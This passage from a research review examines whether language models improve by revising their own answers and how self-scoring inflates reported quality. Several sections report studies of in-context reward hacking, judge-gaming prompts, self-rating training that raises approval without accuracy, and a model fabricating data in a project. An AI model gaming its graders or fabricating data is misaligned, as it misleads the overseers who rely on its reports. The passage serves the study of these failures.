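A model's total score can stay nearly the same whether or not individual answers switch between right and wrong, and Zhang's records contain an example of each. OLMo-3-7B got 533 of 1,319 mathematics problems right both before and after revision, and no answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Its instructions were to keep the old answer unless it found a definite error. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216 after correcting 27 wrong answers and replacing 31 right answers with wrong ones.

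The starting accuracy does not appear in the formula for the limit. With the rates in the example, a model that started at 95% would drop to about 91% after one round and keep falling towards 80%. The rates that Yang and colleagues measured on GSM8K in 2024 include a case like this. The last column applies the formula to them:

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired | Before revision | After one round | Implied limit |
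|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 91.7% | 44.9% | 71.0% | 78.1% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95.6% | 33.8% | 81.3% | 84.0% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.8% | 23.9% | 93.6% | 92.1% | 88% |

GPT-4 Turbo was the best of the three models at keeping right answers, but revision still made its answers worse. If the rates stayed constant, endless revision would leave it no better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. I would not expect that to happen in practice, because of the assumptions the theory makes.

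Prompts change both rates, usually in opposite directions. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B to look for errors on GSM8K, the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 44.9% to 47.9%, but the share of right answers it kept fell from 91.7% to 77.7%. The implied limit on accuracy drops from 84% to 68%, below the model's starting accuracy. A prompt that encouraged confidence had the opposite effect on both rates. In the later paper, asking the same model "Are you sure?" made its GSM8K accuracy fall with each round towards a lower limit.

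### What the theory assumes

The recurrence assumes that in each round the model gets only the question and its last answer, with no earlier answers or feedback. Many real revision loops keep the whole conversation, so a model could detect that it has already tried and rejected an answer, or could become more likely to keep one it has repeated.

The theory also assumes that both rates stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues checked this on one model, Llama3-8B, and found the rates nearly constant. But each rate is an average across different questions in the test set, and the mix of wrong answers changes as the model corrects the easy ones.

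Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Of its 300 errors, 60 are slips it always corrects in the first revision, and 240 are misconceptions it never corrects. The recovery rate in the first round is 20%, so the recurrence predicts an accuracy of 76%, then 81%, and eventually 100%, but the real accuracy stays at 76% after the first round. The equation would still hold for each question separately, with its own $a$ and $b$, but using one pair of rates for the whole set would give a badly wrong forecast.

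Because revision helps some answers and harms others, a developer could revise only the answers that need it. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide from the first answer whether to revise. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only those the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, the classifier left accuracy at 56.1% and missed a gain of nearly 28 points. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that every classifier was tested on fresh questions.

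To test the theory, Yang and colleagues estimated the starting accuracy and the two rates from a single round of revision, then compared the predicted curve with five actual rounds, which is a better test than fitting a curve to all five afterwards. They used eight models and eight test sets, though not every combination. The curves match closely by eye, and accuracy approaches the predicted limit without passing it. However, the paper doesn't quantify the errors, and several other theories would also predict a curve that rises a little and then flattens.

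In a more demanding test, the researchers gave Llama3-8B sets of first answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% right, and the final accuracy was the same each time. This supports the claim that the final accuracy of a loop of this kind doesn't depend on its starting accuracy, at least for one small model.

### Flat curves over five rounds

*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, from the very small SmolLM2-1.7B to Gemini 2.0 Flash, over five rounds of revision. The models answered two sets of questions, one about what an ambiguous pronoun referred to and one that invited common misconceptions. They answered each set both in their own words and by choosing from a list.

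Most accuracy curves were flat after the first round or two. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning sometimes raised accuracy, mainly on the harder pronoun questions, but did not make it keep rising with each round. A model might correct one mistake in the first round and make another in the third.

The two formats produced this result in different ways. When models chose from a fixed list of options, they seldom changed their answers, whether right or wrong. When they answered in their own words, they switched much more often, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Early changes were often helpful, but harmful ones outnumbered them in later rounds, which Rahmani and colleagues attribute to answers drifting away from the question.

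That last pattern doesn't fit the recurrence well. In the worked example, harmful flips become slightly more common as accuracy rises, because there are more right answers that can become wrong, but they never overtake helpful flips. If harmful flips did overtake helpful ones here, at least one of the rates must have changed. It may have changed because the models could see their earlier answers, which the theory assumes they can't. The pattern could also come from noise in the marking, since AI judges graded the free-form answers, and grading an unchanged answer differently in the next round also produces a flip.

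### What a second pass adds

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, asked whether a model that revises its answer is correcting it or merely answering again. They gave five models and a group of crowdworkers the same three tasks: guessing a film reviewer's rating from 1 to 10 from the review's text, picking which of four explanations explained a given answer to a mathematics question, and working out the order or timing of events. The models and crowdworkers then saw an earlier answer with its explanation, and could keep or change the answer.

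The researchers express the effect of a revision as information gain, measured in bits. If a model gives the right answer with probability $p_1$ before revision and $p_2$ after it, the gain is

$$\Delta I = \log_2\frac{p_2}{p_1}$$

A model that was right in five of ten first attempts and six of ten revisions gains 0.26 bits, and one that went from six to five loses the same amount. For ratings, where a guess can be nearly right, the formula uses the mean squared error before ($E_1$) and after ($E_2$) revision: $\Delta I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(E_1/E_2)$. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this only restates accuracy and error in another unit, but it puts the tasks on one scale.

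The gain was close to zero or slightly negative for matching explanations, and clearly negative for film ratings with every model. Tao and colleagues did not calculate it for the questions about events, which had free-form answers. The underlying scores for three of the models and the average crowdworker were:

| | Error in film ratings (lower is better) | Explanations matched | Questions about events |
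|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| People, on average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

People improved on all three tasks. They made fewer changes than the models, and a larger share of their changes helped. On film ratings, they also had more room to improve, and even their revised guesses were less accurate than the first guesses of four of the five models. But room to improve can't explain the difference on the matching task, where people started level with Claude and gained five points while Claude lost a little. People may have benefited from practice or from spending longer on the second pass, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects from skill at revising.

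A further experiment compared revision with a fresh attempt, in which the model answered again without seeing its first answer. Over ten runs of each, all five models did significantly worse with revision on film ratings. On the other two tasks, eight of the ten comparisons showed no significant difference. The other two were both for Claude, which did 2.0 points worse with revision on matching explanations and 1.8 points better on questions about events. This last result contradicts the paper's statement that no model improved significantly.

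The models could distinguish their wrong answers from their right ones to some extent. On the matching task, they were roughly 3 to 21 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, yet accuracy hardly moved. This can happen when most answers are already right and many of the changes to wrong answers produce another wrong answer. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and a model changes 2% of the right ones and 12% of the wrong ones. It loses 16 right answers and changes 24 wrong ones. If only a third of those 24 changes are correct, it gains eight right answers, and accuracy falls from 80% to 79.2%.

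Tao and colleagues then told the models whether each first answer was right, without revealing the correct one. A model that rules out its old answer and guesses among the other three options should correct a third of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% and Claude 37%, GPT-4o matched chance at 33%, and Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B corrected only 17%. In RefineBench, large models fixed most faults once they were given the checklist items they had failed, which identify what is missing. A model told only that its answer is incorrect has to work that out itself.

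Repeating the revision up to five times added almost nothing after the first pass. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, also lost 0.4 and 1.1 points of accuracy on the matching task. Part of the loss came from the prompt, which asked the models to agree or disagree with the earlier answer and told them that agreement was not required. With a neutral prompt, the models changed far fewer film ratings and the loss shrank but did not disappear.

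Tao and colleagues argue that, in general, a model without outside information can't reduce its uncertainty by rereading its own answer. This would be true of an ideal reasoner, which would already have drawn every conclusion the question allows. Real models haven't, so they can still find mistakes by, for example, substituting a solution back into an equation. The argument explains why revision adds little when a model repeats its earlier judgement, but it doesn't show that revision must fail when the model does new reasoning.

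### The case for self-correction

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argued that Huang and colleagues had found self-correction harmful because of their prompt, which told the model to find problems with its answer and then improve it. That wording implies that something is wrong with the answer. Liu and colleagues instead asked the model whether its response was the most appropriate answer, and set the temperature to 0.

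For GPT-3.5 on 1,221 common-sense questions, the change of prompt made a large difference:

| Prompt | Right answers broken | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | | | 75.9% |
| "Find problems" | 149 | 32 | 66.3% |
| Neutral | 11 | 12 | 76.0% |

The neutral prompt prevented nearly all of the changes from right to wrong answers, but also most of the corrections, leaving a net improvement of one question. Across the paper's main test sets, four models each gained between 0.6 and 1.1 points on average. This is good evidence that a leading prompt causes harmful changes, but weak evidence that the models could find their own mistakes. Leading prompts also did harm in Zhang's comparison of five prompts on BoolQ, but there even the most neutral prompt lowered average accuracy across 11 models.

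Two of the Qwen2.5 models gained much more. The one with 7 billion parameters gained 4.3 points, and the one with 14 billion gained 11.7. But the larger model started with a lower score than the smaller one, and on school mathematics it started below even a model with 3 billion parameters, so something other than ability probably lowered the scores of its first answers.

Temperature affected GPT-3.5's revisions much more than GPT-4's. Starting from the same first answers, GPT-3.5's revisions improved results by 0.1 points at a temperature of 0 and worsened them by 2.4 points at a temperature of 1. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 tends to give its verdict before its reasons, so one unlucky random choice can commit it to the wrong verdict, whereas GPT-4 tends to reason first. GPT-4 gained 3.5 points from revision at a temperature of 0, but its first answers at 0.3 were already better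 than those revised answers.

The strongest evidence for self-correction is more recent and comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which used tasks where a second pass might plausibly find something new. One was Boolean satisfiability, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only means going through the clauses.

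Revision raised accuracy on these problems for all five models. Mistral Large improved from 35% to 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Revision changed a correct answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the problems. The models received no outside information, so these results contradict the claim that revision can't help without it.

Gains were less reliable on tasks where answers were harder to check. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 1.2 points. Its harm rate was 27%, even at a temperature of 0. In a word game with no single right move, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 99% of turns, and its score fell.

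Stav and colleagues also compared 23 kinds of puzzle from one difficult collection. Two AI judges rated how easy each kind was to verify and how much reasoning it needed. Average gains from revision correlated with ease of verification (0.65) and with the amount of reasoning needed (0.54). Scores rose 16 points on logic-grid puzzles and fell 4 points on film recommendations.

Some of these gains may come from extra reasoning. In the satisfiability problems, the model was told to verify each clause step by step when revising, but was first asked only for an analysis and an answer. A model given the step-by-step instructions and the same amount of time might have done as well in one longer attempt. But the low harm rate suggests that the models were checking their answers, because a model that just tried again would have changed more right answers to wrong ones.

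The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. Models can correct themselves when the check is easier than the task and different from it. When the second pass relies on the same judgement as the first, a neutral prompt mostly keeps the model from making its work worse. Essays, reports and large programs usually involve both kinds of work, and Stav and colleagues tested none of them. A single revision of a long draft can also both help and harm, for example by correcting a figure in one paragraph and dropping a necessary qualification from the next. In RefineBench, the closest evidence on such work, unguided revision hardly changed the pass rates.

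## How choosing revisions by self-score inflates the score

Revision can make work worse, so in many revision loops the model scores each new version, and the software keeps it only if it scores higher than the current one. This rule guarantees that the recorded score never falls, but the quality of the work still can if the scores are inaccurate. The score can rise for ten rounds without the work improving. This can happen because of random scoring errors, since the rule keeps whichever version happened to score highest, or because the model makes the same mistake when it judges as when it writes.

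### Keeping the luckiest score

Suppose that a model writes a first draft and ten revisions, and that all eleven versions have the same true quality, $q$. Its score for version $t$ is

$$s_t = q + e_t$$

where the errors $e_t$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. None of these scores is biased, since the average of many gradings would be $q$ for every version. But the software replaces the current version only when a new one scores higher, so after $n$ gradings the recorded score is the largest of $n$ draws.

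All $n$ scores fall below $q + \sigma z$ with probability $\Phi(z)^n$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw is less than $z$. Differentiating gives the density of the largest draw, and averaging over that density gives the expected recorded score:

$$E[\max(s_1,\dots,s_n)] = q + c_n\sigma, \qquad c_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The constant $c_n$ is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.56, for two scores and 1.59 for eleven. The table assumes a standard deviation of 4 points on a 100-point scale.

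| Revisions tried | $c_n$ | Expected rise in the recorded score | Revisions accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.27 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.0 | 4.2 |

After ten revisions, the recorded score is about 6 points higher, although no version is better than the first draft. The first revision has an even chance of outscoring the draft, but the tenth has only a one-in-eleven chance of outscoring every earlier version, because each of the eleven scores is equally likely to be the highest. The recorded score therefore rises quickly and then flattens, which misleadingly resembles a model fixing the obvious faults first and then running out of things to fix.

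Real revisions do differ in quality, so choosing by score helps, though less than the score suggests. Suppose the eleven versions vary in quality around a common average with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the noise is still 4. The scores then have a standard deviation of 5, and the highest is on average 7.9 points above the mean. Differences in quality account for only $9/25$ of the variance in the scores, so the chosen version is on average 2.9 points better than the mean, and the other 5 points are luck. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

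Successive versions also share most of their text, so the judge's errors about them are probably not independent. An error that raises all the scores equally can't favour one version over another. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, the expected rise shrinks to $c_n\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.5, ten revisions add an expected 4.5 points instead of 6.3.

A developer can remove the inflation that comes from luck by discarding the winning score and grading the chosen version again. The new score was not used to choose the version, so its expected error is zero.

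### When writer and judge share a mistake

Grading a second time removes only random error, not a systematic error that affects both the writing and the scores. Suppose a rubric gives credit for vivid detail, and a model counts any adjective as vivid detail. The model grades a draft and recommends more detail, then revises the draft by adding adjectives. It gives each new version a higher score, though a human reader may find each one more tiresome than the last.

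The score then needs another term:

$$s_t = q_t + b_t + e_t$$

where $b_t$ is the judge's systematic error about version $t$. Scoring the same version again in a fresh context gives $q_t + b_t + e'_t$. The noise is new, but $b_t$ is still there if the misreading comes from the model itself. Two made-up loops, both with a true quality of 60 throughout, show the difference:

| Cause of the rise over ten revisions | Recorded score | Average fresh-context score | True quality |
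|---|---|---|---|
| Luck, with $\sigma = 4$ | 66.3 | 60 | 60 |
| Shared mistake that adds 1 point per round | 70 | 70 | 60 |

Shared mistakes can inflate scores even in a loop that always keeps the newest version, because the judge's advice alone can steer the writer. This inflation can also grow further over repeated rounds. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes choosing among a fixed writer's outputs from repeatedly adapting to a fixed judge. Choosing can find only text the model would already write occasionally, and in the table above, luck adds only about 4 points more to the score with a hundred revisions than with ten. Over successive rounds, adapting can produce text the model would almost never have written on its first attempt.

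Regrading in a fresh context can also remove systematic errors that come from the conversation, such as self-attribution bias, the extra credit a model gives to work in its own turn. A lower score after regrading therefore doesn't prove that luck had inflated the first score.

### Ten rounds of translation

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, tested six models in a loop that accepted a revision only if its self-score was higher. At each step the model saw only the latest version or feedback. The main task was translating 100 sentences each from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. The models also solved mathematics problems and wrote texts that had to include about 30 given words.

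The first of the study's two statistics is the average score gap. For $n$ outputs with expected self-scores $E[\hat\theta_i]$ and true scores $\theta_i$,

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(E[\hat\theta_i]-\theta_i\right)$$

An average of zero can hide a lopsided pattern, such as one output underrated by 10 points and two overrated by 5. The second statistic, distance skewness, measures how far the gaps are from being symmetric around zero:

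$$\text{dSkew} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } |g_i-g_j|}{\text{mean of } |g_i+g_j|}$$

where $g_i$ is the gap for output $i$, and both means cover every pair of outputs, including each output paired with itself. The statistic is 0 when overrating and underrating mirror each other and 1 when every gap is the same nonzero number. For the gaps −10, 5 and 5, it is 0.25.

Translations started at 0 and lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, down to −25. Most of the analysis used BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference translation, as the reference measure and converted its results to the human scale. As a check, one graduate student marked 50 Yoruba translations from the start and 50 from the tenth round for each of three models.

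| Model | Human score, round 0 → 10 | Self-score, round 0 → 10 | Reported bias, round 0 → 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 | 9.62 → 17.6 |

After ten rounds, all three models rated their translations as almost perfect, but the student found them about as bad as before. The errors in GPT-4's scores also became more one-sided, with distance skewness rising from 0.45 to 0.69. GPT-3.5's bias grew least, but only because its first scores were already close to the maximum. Gemini's reported starting bias doesn't match the 8.4 gap between the two scores in the same row, so its true increase may be slightly larger than reported.

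Relying on a single student annotator is a weakness, but it affects the measured change between rounds less than the scores themselves. If the student marked too harshly in both rounds, the harshness cancels out when the rounds are compared. BLEURT can penalise a correct translation for wording that differs from the reference, but it also showed no real improvement for GPT-4 and Gemini.

One Yoruba sentence described four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 first translated this as four rats "without diabetes that have developed diabetes", then revised it to "four healthy rats" and then to "four non-diabetic rats". Every version got the animal, the number and the direction of the change wrong.

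| Version | Human score | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| First translation | −11 | −11 |
| First revision | −12 | −10 |
| Second revision | −11 | 0 |

The rule accepted both revisions, including the one that the human marked down. GPT-4's first score matched the human's exactly, so it could find these errors. It then gave full marks to a sentence with the same meaning. It seems more likely that GPT-4 scored inconsistently than that it consistently misunderstood the Yoruba, because then it would have passed the first translation too.

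Inconsistency of this kind could explain the entire rise in GPT-4's average score. Suppose that every translation contains three major errors that revision never fixes, and that GPT-4 detects each error half of the time, independently at each grading. A careful human would score each translation −15. GPT-4's first score would average −7.5, and the best of its eleven scores would average −1.2, because it would probably miss all three errors in at least one of the eleven gradings. These figures are close to the measured ones. The calculation doesn't show that inconsistency caused the rise, since a steadily growing shared mistake could produce the same averages. Grading the final translations once more would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Xu and colleagues don't report such a test.

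They did test selection without revision, and it was enough to inflate the scores. Each of three smaller models wrote between 1 and 32 translations of a sentence and picked the one it scored highest. Llama 2 7B's bias rose from 8.8 with one translation to 20.9 with 32, and DeepSeekMoE's rose from 14.8 to 18.5. Mixtral's fell slightly at four translations before rising to 18.5.

Other results are consistent with a shared preference for familiar style. When GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrased translations by a different system, the reference scores fell and the models' bias rose. Over the rounds of revision, an automatic measure of fluency and understandability improved, but accuracy did not. A judge that overweighted fluent English would have scored the later versions higher.

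Revision did improve the texts in the word-inclusion task, where a program could check the results by matching strings. GPT-3.5 included every required word in about 2% of its first texts and about 20% by the fifth round, but it still overestimated the improvement.

### Essays judged inside and outside the loop

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, made the comparison that the translation study lacked. Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Developers know it mainly from training, which adjusts a model's numerical weights. In-context reward hacking happens within a conversation, with the weights unchanged.

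The researchers started from 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. One copy of a model, the judge, gave advice and scores from 1 to 10 for conventions, depth, details, style and the essay overall. Another copy, the author, rewrote the essay, and the cycle repeated for five revisions. The judge and the author could each see either one or three earlier rounds, which made four settings and 92 essay trajectories per model. Every new essay replaced the old one whatever its score, so choosing revisions by score can't explain any inflation here.

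Three of 23 annotators, all with a background in the humanities, rated each essay using the same rubric. No annotator saw two versions from the same trajectory. The model also scored each essay in a fresh context where, like the human raters, it couldn't see the earlier versions or advice.

With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop gave the original essays about the same scores as people did, but rated the revisions much higher. In the last round, human ratings fell while the judge's stayed high. When the same model scored the essays in a fresh context, its scores remained close to the human ones, so the conversation must have contributed to the inflation.

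Whether the author and the judge saw the same history mattered most. The scores diverged from human ratings when both saw one earlier round, and diverged further when both saw three. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant, even though the two together had more to read than when each saw one round. But with only 23 essays per setting, a real gap could easily have failed to reach significance.

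Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model. The scores for separate criteria are consistent with this explanation. Human and model scores both kept rising for conventions, which covers grammar and punctuation, but on the other criteria the human scores levelled off after one revision or later fell. A model's judgments of grammar probably match readers' judgments better than its judgments of depth do.

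But a misreading built into the model should also have affected the fresh-context judge, whose scores stayed close to the human ratings. A better version is that the shared conversation leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. For example, the judge may ask for more personal reflection and then reward the essay for adding it, without checking whether the reflection is any good. This explanation doesn't easily fit the settings with unequal histories, because the judge could see an earlier round there too. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that shared history matters than it does for any particular reason why.

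GPT-4's scores were also too high in the middle rounds, but human ratings rose towards the end, and the gap between the two was smaller than for GPT-3.5. Two models are too few to show that capability reduces the problem, though Xu and colleagues' Llama 2 results are consistent with it. The bias of the largest Llama 2 model levelled off after about five rounds, while the bias of the smaller ones kept growing.

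### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the essay experiment with current models. The closest newer evidence is in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), which studies models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 families. These models are newer than GPT-4 but small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and judged whether each program was correct. Hidden tests determined the true pass rate. The model approved a single program roughly 47% of the time, while the true pass rate was 27%, a gap of 20 percentage points. When the model chose one program from the 16, its approval rate rose to roughly 88% but the true pass rate only to 29%, a gap of 59 points. The experiment involved no revision, training or shared conversation, so selection alone widened the gap.

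Stronger judges reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When Qwen3-8B judged the same programs and made its own choices, the gap was 38 points at 16 candidates. In a similar test on competition mathematics, Ministral-3-8B judged its own answers, and the gap was 35 points.

Luck can't be the only cause, because different models made the same mistakes. Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B all accepted the same 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the share that independent errors would produce. Each judge saw only the problem and the program, so some shared errors remain even when a second model judges in a fresh context.

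Developers see similar effects when they use a judge to improve instructions instead of outputs. Wahi describes software that rewrote a model's prompt to raise a judge's score. The share of explanations the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding defects stayed the same. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the new prompt made the model begin every explanation with a standard preamble full of terms the judge favoured. This is worse than a single inflated answer because the prompt affects every later task that uses it.

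The same paper includes a small example of selection affecting the judge itself. The developers tuned the judge's prompt on 15 cases until the judge agreed with human labels on 12 of them (80%). On the full set of 54, it agreed on 28 (51.9%). If the 15 cases were part of the full set, the judge agreed with the human labels on only 16 of the other 39.

### An exact check that accepts worse versions

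Luck and shared mistakes both involve errors by the judge. But Moser, Frolov and colleagues proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026) that the true score can fall even when the check makes no errors about what it measures.

Their construction uses $2k$ tasks and a time limit. The measured score counts tasks that a program solves within the limit, and the true score counts tasks it solves eventually. At the start, the program solves every task, but always too slowly. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another. After $i$ updates, the program solves $i$ tasks quickly, solves $2k-2i$ slowly and fails $i$. The measured score is therefore $i$, and the true score is $2k-i$. With six tasks:

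| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update lowers the true score but raises the measured score, so the check is right to accept it by its own standard. With $2k$ tasks, after $k$ updates the true score has halved and the measured score has risen to equal it. None of the updates requires luck or an attempt to trick the check.

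Repeating the check in a fresh context would return the same number, because the check doesn't measure the lost abilities. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally running a longer evaluation. With a long enough time limit, the six-task program would score 6, 5, 4 and then 3, making the decline obvious. A similar problem could occur with a long report if the model scored only the first few pages and each revision improved the opening but made the rest worse.

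The proof shows that such a sequence exists, so passing an accurate test at every update doesn't guarantee that the series is an improvement overall. It doesn't show how often real revisions behave this way, and programs that always answer just after the deadline are an artificial case.

### Training a model on its own ratings

Inflated scores matter more when developers also train the model on them, an approach that *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) made well known. In that paper, a single model wrote responses, judged them, and added the results to its training data over several iterations. Xu and colleagues ran their test with up to 32 translations because such training starts by choosing among many outputs by self-score.

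Training a model on its own ratings can produce odd results when the ratings have no outside standard, as a small experiment from October 2026 shows. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B on 2,400 prompts, mostly questions about the model itself and moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. The rating reply was rewarded only for containing a valid number, so the training did not directly teach the model to give higher ratings, but it did strengthen the answers that tended to receive them.

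The ratings were already high before training. In one test, the model named a single number in 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those numbers were 9. Zhong then ran the training 60 times with different random seeds. The runs produced very different outputs, including claims of humanlike feelings, party loyalty and strings of hyphenated nonsense. In at least one run, the model learned to answer by announcing a complete draft that deserved 10 out of 10.

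Runs that used the same one of the two versions of the rating question saw the same prompts in the same order, so chance must have strongly affected their results. The training compared 16 answers to each prompt, and when most ratings are near the top of the scale, small accidental differences may decide which answers it reinforces. Zhong did not test this explanation and describes the work as a toy project. The prompts had no right answers, so the experiment can't measure how far the ratings diverged from quality.

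Zhou compared a model's approval of its own answers with their accuracy. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics questions, judged its own answers, and then trained to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing written reasoning. Over two rounds of training, the share of its own answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers instead, approval did not inflate.

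The training had made wrong answers more convincing to other models too. A Llama judge's approval rate for wrong answers rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma judge's rose from 76% to 92%. Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers. None of these judges saw an earlier conversation, so this is the clearest evidence that scoring in a fresh context can miss errors that models share.

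How large the gap can grow depends on how many answers are wrong. If a share $A$ of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $r$ of right ones, then

$$\text{approval rate} - A = (1-A)f - Ar \leq 1-A$$

Strong models on easy tasks have little room for this kind of inflation. The most a model can overstate its success rate falls from 80 points when it is right 20% of the time to 16 points when it is right 84% of the time. When Zhou allowed Qwen3-4B to reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84% before training, and the gap after training was only 9 points.

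The judge got 93% of these problems right when it worked without seeing the proposed answer, yet it approved 72% of wrong answers even when the prompt told it to recalculate. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it approved only 1.2%. This remedy needs a judge that can do the task and an answer that can be matched exactly, so it would be hard to apply to an essay. It also backfired in the coding experiment for the smallest Qwen model, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

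Zhou then based the training reward on a stricter form of the check, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The stricter check stopped the inflation, but the model's accuracy at mathematics again stayed roughly flat.

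## Separating real improvement from grader noise and extra working time

A score can rise between rounds even when nobody selects versions by score and the grader's comments don't help. The second grading may come out higher by chance, and another round gives the writer more time to work. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, measured both effects with seven current models.

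### Seven models as writers and graders

The models were Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 Flash. Each writer had to choose a dataset, download and clean it, fit a statistical model, and write a short paper about the result. It had 40 minutes and 60 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or saving a file) for the first version.

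Software then ran the project from scratch in a clean copy of the writer's computing environment and recorded which steps failed. A grader received the files and this record and marked 26 rubric items worth 108 points, and Alexander converted the score to a percentage. The writer saw the marks, the comments and the record, and had another 30 minutes and 40 tool calls to revise. Each run produced three graded versions.

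Each of the seven models graded work by every model, including itself, which gives 49 pairs of writer and grader. Each pair had three runs, for a total of 147. All seven models also graded the first and final versions from every run, so their scores can be compared on identical work.

The grader saw only the current version, not earlier drafts or scores, so inflation from a shared conversation can't explain the results. The newest version always replaced the previous one, which rules out inflation from keeping the luckiest score. But the writer received the record of the run, which is external feedback, even when it graded its own work, so these runs were not pure self-refinement.

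### Where the 17 points came from

The average score rose from 59% for the first version to 76% for the third. The first revision added about 13 points and the second about 5. Scores fell in 18 of the 147 runs at the first revision and in 35 at the second. In 16 runs, the final score was lower than the first.

Part of the rise comes from four rules that set a project's overall score to 0 if it breaks any of them. One rule forbids made-up data in the paper. Under these rules, 24 projects scored 0 in the first round and 5 did in the third. Without the zeros, the average rises from about 71% to about 79%, so the rules account for roughly half of the 17-point rise. The split is rough because weak projects that no longer scored 0 were included in the later average and pulled it down.

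Most of those zeros were deserved. Haiku made up data and presented them as real in 15 of its 21 first versions, and replacing invented data with real data is a large improvement by any standard. Other zeros were grading mistakes. Haiku gave 0 to four first versions by other models that none of the other six graders scored at 0. If those four projects deserved about 75% and later received it, correcting Haiku's mistakes would add about 2 points to the average rise without any change in the work.

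Some revisions did real damage. Of the 294 revisions, 26 broke a working project, and in 24 of those the writer had run out of time or tool calls before it ended the session. When writers ended the session themselves, they broke only 2 of 115 working projects. In one run, Gemini had a score of 99% and a single comment to address, about the discussion section. It rewrote the section with a command that also corrupted two formatting codes, then spent its remaining tool calls on repairs, and its score fell to 89%.

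The rise doesn't depend much on the grader that gave the feedback. When the six models other than the writer scored the work, the average went from 58% to 73%, a gain of 15 points instead of 17.

### How large grader noise is

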